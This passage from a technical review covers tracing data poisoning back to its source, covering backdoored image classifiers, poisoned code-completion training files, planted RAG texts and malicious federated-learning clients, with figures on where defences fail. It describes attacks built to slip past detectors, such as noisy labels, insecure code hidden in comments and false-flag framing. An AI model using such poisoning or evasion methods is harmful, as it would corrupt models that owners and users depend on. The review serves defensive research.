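Rose and colleagues prove a version of this. Let α be the share of clean data. Training minimises

α · (loss on clean data) + (1 − α) · (loss on poisoned data)

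Suppose some model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data, which is plausible for a backdoor. That model minimises the sum for every α between 0 and 1, and any model that does worse on either kind has a higher sum. Removing one of the two malicious owners changes α but leaves some poison, so the best models stay the same.

The proof applies to perfect retraining from scratch. Practical unlearning is less vulnerable because it trains the model to give no clear answer on the removed samples, which weakens the backdoor even if other owners hold copies. That would explain why it still identified every owner of BadNets-poisoned data.

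But this shortcut has its own weakness, which Rose and colleagues exposed with a "noisy" BadNets attack. The attack gives many of the poisoned images random labels, so the model only slightly prefers the attacker's label and unlearning has little confidence to remove. Unlearning accused 22% of malicious owners when there was one and none when there were four, while UTrace accused 99% and 95%. Two members of the team, Lycklama and Hithnawi, had helped develop Camel, the earlier owner-by-owner unlearning tool, so they were partly criticising their own work.

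The argument does not apply directly to Shan and colleagues' tool, which also uses unlearning. Their tool ignores who sent each sample, so it should group the same poison from four suppliers into one cluster. The noisy attack might still interfere with the tool, because the tool also relies on changes in the model's confidence, but Rose and colleagues tested only the owner-by-owner method.

### False flags

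The false accusations discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker can also try to cause one deliberately, which is called a false flag. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024), which is about tracing hacking groups, describes some that imitate another group's recognisable methods to mislead investigators.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could frame an innocent supplier by crafting an input that the model misclassifies and that their tool traces to that supplier's data. They argue that this is harder than an ordinary evasion attack because the attacker needs access to the training data, but they did not test it. Their successful tests on evasion attacks don't show whether the tool can resist framing, because none of those attacks was designed to frame anyone.

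A simpler approach is to report a mistake that never happened. UTrace assumes that clients report misclassified inputs honestly. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy called Arc. During training, Arc produces a cryptographic receipt that links the model to the exact data it was trained on. When a client later asks for a prediction, Arc extends the receipt to cover the input and the result. An audit can then confirm that the model made this prediction and that no data owner has swapped their dataset since. This prevents clients from inventing a mistake, but they can still stage one with a carefully crafted input, because the model really does make that prediction.

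An attacker can also manipulate the scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed that one participant in joint training can inflate its measured contribution by adding a few synthetic samples, without reducing the model's accuracy. Most honest participants' shares fell, while a few stayed level or rose slightly. The study tested an attacker seeking credit, not a search for a culprit, but Gao and colleagues warn that manipulated scores could lead a system to misidentify harmful participants. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated a related measure of influence with access only to a model's outputs.

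Influence scores can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites research which found that influence estimates vary a lot between training runs and should be trusted only when they agree across runs. The results also depend on what is measured. In one test on a backdoored language model, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranked training samples by gradient similarity. When the ranking used the loss on the model's whole response, 15% of the samples in the top-scoring 5% were poisoned, not much better than the 11% for random scores. When it used the margin by which the model preferred its answer, 34% were. An investigator should therefore repeat a trace on several newly trained models, and with more than one measure, before naming a supplier.

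### Records of where the data came from

Investigators can't assign blame from a list of poisoned samples alone. Shan and colleagues say that investigators also need provenance records, which show where each sample came from, and must be confident that these records are accurate and hard to tamper with. The researchers left this as an open problem in 2022.

In *OriginBlame*, Xue (2026) found that common version-control tools for data are too coarse to link a single training record to its author, because they track whole files or datasets. OriginBlame stores a fingerprint of each record, along with the record's source and that source's authors. Xue designed it for people who want their data removed from a training set. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting by whole dataset removed up to 101 times as much data as necessary, while deleting by record removed about 1.3 times as much.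 Storing this information slowed data processing by 1% to 19%, depending on the software.

The system has some important gaps for an investigation. It can't reconstruct origins that nobody recorded at the time. It copies authorship from the source, so it repeats any false names, and one record may list several authors. It also links each record to its original source without recording the steps in between, so if a broker or labeller added the poison, the record could point to the wrong party.

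A second line of work makes records tamper-evident. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes the following fingerprint for each training sample:

fingerprint = SHA-256(sample's name, label, fingerprints of its files)

SHA-256 is a standard function whose output, or fingerprint, changes completely if any part of the input changes. The system combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value, the root, represents the whole dataset. Once the owner has published the root, nobody can change even one label unnoticed. Checking one of 50,000 samples takes about 16 fingerprints. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the field, describes a wider shift from editable logs to records of this kind.

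If the model's owner fingerprints the data just before training, the fingerprint will include any poison already there. A fingerprint that each supplier signs on delivery would be much more useful. A flagged image that matches the signed delivery came from the supplier in that form, while one that doesn't match changed later, perhaps on a server that the attacker had broken into.

Many datasets lack even basic records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes missing and ambiguous information about the origins of widely used text collections, and argues that a cryptographic proof of how a model was trained is "hollow" without credible claims about the training data. *TAIBOM* (2025) says model cards, the short documents developers publish about their models, are unsuitable for forensic work because they don't track dataset versions.

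Records can also clear a supplier. Most systems can show only that a model was trained on certain data, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model was not trained on it. This would help a supplier whose images the model's owner bought but never used.

### What a person still has to check

Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. For clean-label poison, comparing the flagged images with their originals gives better evidence than inspecting them by eye or retraining without them.

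Even if a change is confirmed, the supplier may not have made it. A company that collected images from the web may have downloaded the poison from an expired domain that the attacker had bought. The company's signed delivery would match, and the investigator would still need to find out where the company got the images.

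## Evidence from code models, retrieval systems and federated learning

The results so far come mostly from image and malware classifiers. Researchers have since studied traceback in code completion, document retrieval and federated learning. There too, existing defences find some crude attacks but miss much of the poison in subtler ones. Tools built around the observed mistake usually do better.

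However, none of the three main studies tested spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, Deep k-NN or a norm-based filter. The studies also aren't independent, because Minghong Fang co-wrote all three. Each presents a new tool that beats older ones.

| Setting | Poisoned item | Amount of poison in the tests | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | a code file in the training data | 20 files among 80,000 clean ones (140 in one attack) | yes |
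| Document retrieval | a text in a document store | 5 texts per targeted question | no |
| Federated learning | a participant who sends harmful updates | usually 20 of 100 participants | yes |

### Code completion

A code-completion model suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Companies fine-tune such models (train them further) on public code, so an attacker can publish files that teach the model to suggest insecure code after a certain comment. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao and colleagues tested eight such attacks, each with three types of insecure code. One type switches off the check that a program is connected to the right server. The attacks worked between 17% and 89% of the time.

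Gao and colleagues ran four existing defences on one of the three types, which concerns unsafe web-page templates.

| Defence | How it looks for poison | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | scans for known kinds of insecure code | 47–100% |
| Language-model detection | has a language model judge the code | 62–89% |
| K-means | groups files by the code model's internal representations | 67–91% |
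| Spectral clustering | does the same with another grouping algorithm | 55–91% |

Spectral clustering and spectral signatures are different methods, despite their similar names. The code scanner CodeQL missed every poisoned file in four of the attacks. Two of those attacks hide the insecure code in comments, which scanners usually skip, and the other two disguise the name of the software library they use.

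Gao and colleagues think that clustering fails because attackers write the poisoned code to look harmless, so it doesn't form a separate group. The small amount of poison may matter just as much. Activation clustering examines one class at a time, but code files have no classes, so it has to find 20 poisoned files among 80,000. K-means tends to split data along its largest differences, which here might be between web code and scientific code.

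Their own tool, CodeTracer, starts from a completion that a user has reported:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the user's prompt and the insecure completion. It writes a "fingerprint" that contains the type of vulnerability, a simplified version of the code, likely disguises and the harmful snippet itself.
2. A separate network converts the snippet and every function in the training files into vectors. Each file's score is the similarity between the snippet and the file's closest function. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
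3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

CodeTracer scores each function separately, so an attacker can't hide the harmful one by adding harmless functions to the file. When Gao and colleagues padded the harmful function itself with unrelated code, CodeTracer still missed only 5% of the poison.

They also tried replacing step 3 with k-means, which helps show how much of the tool's advantage comes from using the reported completion. The table gives averages over the eight attacks on the template code.

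| Method | Uses the reported completion | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on the model's representations | no | 76% |
| K-means on the scores from step 2 | yes | 51% |
| CodeTracer | yes | 1% |

K-means did better against all eight attacks when it used the completion, but having a language model read the code helped more. The comparison is approximate because the two k-means tests used different networks to represent the code.

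The event-based method of Shan and colleagues also uses the completion, but it missed 17–89% of the poisoned files across the three types of insecure code, while CodeTracer missed at most 3%. Shan and colleagues' method took only 86 seconds per report, which is quick for a procedure that fine-tunes a copy of the model in every round. Gao and colleagues may therefore have run a simplified version, although they say they used the official code for every rival method.

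CodeTracer has high recall but low precision. It flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per attack, so for the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files, only 22–44% of the flagged files were poisoned. The paper reports this as a false-positive rate of 0.00, because even 72 files is less than 0.1% of 80,000. An investigator would need to check the flagged files by hand, which is feasible for under 100 files.

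The same rounding affects a test in which Gao and colleagues planted four attacks in the same data and traced a completion that only one of the attacks had caused. They report a false-positive rate of 0.00. But if CodeTracer had wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks, the rate would be 0.0008, which also rounds to 0.00. The test therefore doesn't show that CodeTracer can distinguish one attacker's files from another's.

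### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up texts relevant to a question and uses them to write its answer. An attacker can plant false texts in the document store. The model never trains on these texts, so it contains no backdoor for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. The investigator can also replay the event much more easily than with training data, by deleting a text and asking the question again, without any unlearning.

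*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a tool for finding the poisoned texts behind a reported wrong answer. It retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question, and a language model judges whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics removes the texts it flags and retrieves again until it has five that pass.

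The RAGForensics paper compares its method with six others on three question collections and three attacks. The perplexity filters measure how surprising a text is to a language model, and flag texts more surprising than either all or 90% of a clean sample. One of the keyword methods comes from RobustRAG, a defence that answers the question from each text separately and compares the keywords in those answers. The table gives the range over all nine combinations of question collection and attack.

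| Method | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above all clean samples | 28–100% | 0–86% |
| Perplexity above 90% of clean samples | 0–100% | 0–80% |
| Keywords in the answer from each text | 24–84% | 1–18% |
| Keywords in each text | 0–72% | 9–49% |
| Asking the model which texts it used | 0–33% | 0–3% |
| Method of Shan and colleagues, adapted | 0–63% | 0–22% |
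| RAGForensics | 0–3% | 0–3% |

The first row contains an error. In one test, the filter supposedly missed 57% of the poisoned texts and flagged 86% of the clean ones, but had an overall accuracy of 0%, which is impossible.

These baselines had more information than the adapted defences in the image tests. They examined only the texts retrieved for the reported question, and the keyword methods also used the wrong answer. This still wasn't enough, because a clean text can contain the same keyword as the wrong answer, and a language model can write false texts that aren't surprising. On one collection, both perplexity filters missed every poisoned text.

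Simple attacks were again easier to trace. In one attack, the planted text explicitly instructs the model to give a certain answer. The adapted version of Shan and colleagues' method missed at most 2% of these texts, but it missed 30–63% of the texts that argued for the wrong answer without an instruction. That version has a language model sort the five texts into two groups and then tests each group. It doesn't use gradients or unlearning, so its failures are weak evidence about the original method.

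RAGForensics probably has high precision as well as high recall because it searches few texts. With about five poisoned and five clean texts per question, wrongly flagging 2.7% of the clean ones would still give a precision of about 97%. The same error rate on 80,000 code files would produce over 2,000 false positives.

RAGForensics was less successful on code. When Gao and colleagues ran it on their code attacks, it missed more than 60% of the poisoned files in most tests. Zhang and colleagues also say it can't trace attacks that aim for random wrong answers, because these answers give too little information about the texts behind them.

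### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the clients the current model, they train it on their own data, and the server combines the updates they send back. The server can't examine individual samples, so the investigator looks for malicious clients instead, as UTrace does.

Jia and colleagues first tested defences that run during training. One of these, FLDetector, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. The team tested it on five datasets against three attacks. The scaling attack plants a trigger in the clients' data and can enlarge the updates those clients send. ALIE uses the same poisoned data but computes updates that are hard to detect. The edge attack has no trigger and mislabels unusual inputs.

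| Attack | Malicious clients missed by FLDetector | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 5–100% | 4–98% |
| ALIE | 100% | 91–100% |
| Edge | 25–100% | 28–90% |

In three of the ALIE tests, FLDetector flagged every honest client and no malicious ones. It separated the two groups perfectly but picked the wrong one, presumably because the attackers' computed updates were more consistent than the honest ones. Jia and colleagues did not run FLDetector as a traceback tool after the attack, but if the server had saved all the updates, doing so should flag the same honest clients.

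The study also tested four robust aggregation rules, which limit the effect of suspicious updates when the server combines them. On handwritten digits, all four cut the scaling attack's success rate from 95% to about 1%. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked 64–95% of the time against these rules.

Jia and colleagues then used their traceback tool, FLForensics, on the CIFAR-10 models trained with these rules. It found all 20 malicious clients in every case. It wrongly flagged three of the 80 honest clients under one rule and none under the other three rules. This evidence is unusually relevant because the attacks had already got past a defence.

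FLForensics needs the server to save the model and the clients' updates at regular intervals. It then calculates how much each client i contributed to the mistake:

s_i = −Σ_t α_t · ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t)ᵀ g_t,i

Here x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label, w_t is the model in round t, g_t,i is the client's update and α_t is the learning rate. The score is high if the client's updates made the model more confident in the wrong label.

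Honest clients with many ship photos also get high scores when the wrong label is "ship", so FLForensics calculates a second score, s′, with the same label but a random image. This score is high for these honest clients but low for malicious ones. The tool groups clients by their two scores and keeps the groups with a positive average s. It flags a group if its ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

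Suppose 20 malicious clients average 8 for s and 1 for s′, and 10 honest clients with many ship photos average 7 and 9. The combined ratio is (20 × 1 + 10 × 9) / (20 × 8 + 10 × 7), or 0.48. The tool flags the malicious group because its ratio is 0.13, and passes the honest group, which has a ratio of 1.29.

This rule will usually flag somebody even if the mistake was an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores clearly differ. In a test, this check correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

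The next table compares FLForensics with other event-based methods on the same 15 combinations of attack and dataset. Jia and colleagues gave the two older methods access to the clients' data, which a real server wouldn't have, and added a clustering step to GAS because it only ranks samples.

| Method | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 0–50% | 0–38% |
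| GAS with clustering | 0–100% | 1–41% |
| FLForensics without the random image | 0–50% | 0–16% |
| FLForensics | 0–13% | 0–4% |

In the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, the method of Shan and colleagues flagged all 20 malicious clients but also ten honest ones, so a third of the clients it identified as attackers were honest.

The random image also helps in ordinary training. Jia and colleagues sampled an unbalanced dataset of 20,431 images from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of it. Shan and colleagues' method found all the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images, which implies a precision of about 37%. A version of FLForensics that scores individual images had a precision of about 93%. Other event-based tools could probably use a random image as a control in the same way.

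### Fine-tuning data for language models

No published study seems to have used spectral signatures or a nearest-neighbour filter to trace an observed attack through a language model's fine-tuning data. One obstacle is that both methods rely on class labels, which chatbot fine-tuning text doesn't have.

The closest tests of clustering are on filters that run before training. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-and-answer data in which 10% of the samples were poisoned. The attacks made the model add a malicious link to its answers. CUBE clusters samples by a network's internal representations, much like activation clustering, and GraCeFul clusters them by their gradients. The precision figures below are derived from the published results.

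| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 19–55% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 100% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54–100% |

Zhao and colleagues prefer their own filter, GradSentry, because even a few missed samples might preserve a backdoor. An investigator would have good reason to prefer GraCeFul, because its lists contained almost no clean samples.

GradSentry examines each sample separately. It calculates the sample's gradient at the model's output layer and breaks this matrix into 16 main directions. If p_j is the share of the gradient's strength in direction j, then

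entropy = −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log 16

The result is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned samples have higher entropy because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from them.

Answer length may be a simpler explanation. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to produce, so the gradient for a very short answer can't spread over many directions. All the attacks added the same phrase to the answers, which made them longer. If length explains the result, GradSentry could miss an attack that replaces a short answer with another short one.

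The amount of poison also limits what these results show. Both clustering filters did badly when more than half of the data was poisoned. The lowest rate tested was 1%, 40 times the rate in most of the code attacks.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, extended the nearest-neighbour idea to pairs of images and text, including data for fine-tuning models that answer questions about images. Instead of comparing labels, one of their measures finds the ten most similar images and checks whether the accompanying texts are similar too:

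support(i) = (1/10) · Σ_j sim(text i, text j), summed over the ten neighbours j

A photo of a frog with a caption about ships would have low support. TraceGuard combines support with other signs, such as phrases that recur in suspicious samples. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. At those rates, if 1% of a dataset were poisoned, only about 16% of the removed samples would be poison. TraceGuard also removed 5–20% of the data in datasets with no poison. Li and colleagues warn that removing a sample doesn't prove that its contributor had bad intentions.

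Event-based tracing looks more promising here too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes RepT, which starts from a prompt that sets off a backdoor. In a test where 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained the added trigger "TY", RepT identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly. However, a text search for "TY" could have found the same examples.

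All these methods need the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests ways to recover the trigger from the model when the attacker has deleted the data or an auditor has only a published model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also audits fine-tuned models without their training data. Neither approach can identify a supplier on its own.

For owners who do have the data, the reported output could replace the missing class label. In the code tests, CodeTracer's shortlist of 500 files contained nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, which raised the share of poison from 0.025% to about 4%. In image tests with a similar share, SPECTRE found nearly all of the poison and spectral signatures found less than half. Nobody has tried either tool on such a shortlist. Both could still fail if poisoned code is as well hidden as Gao and colleagues think, but the test would be easy to add to their experiment.
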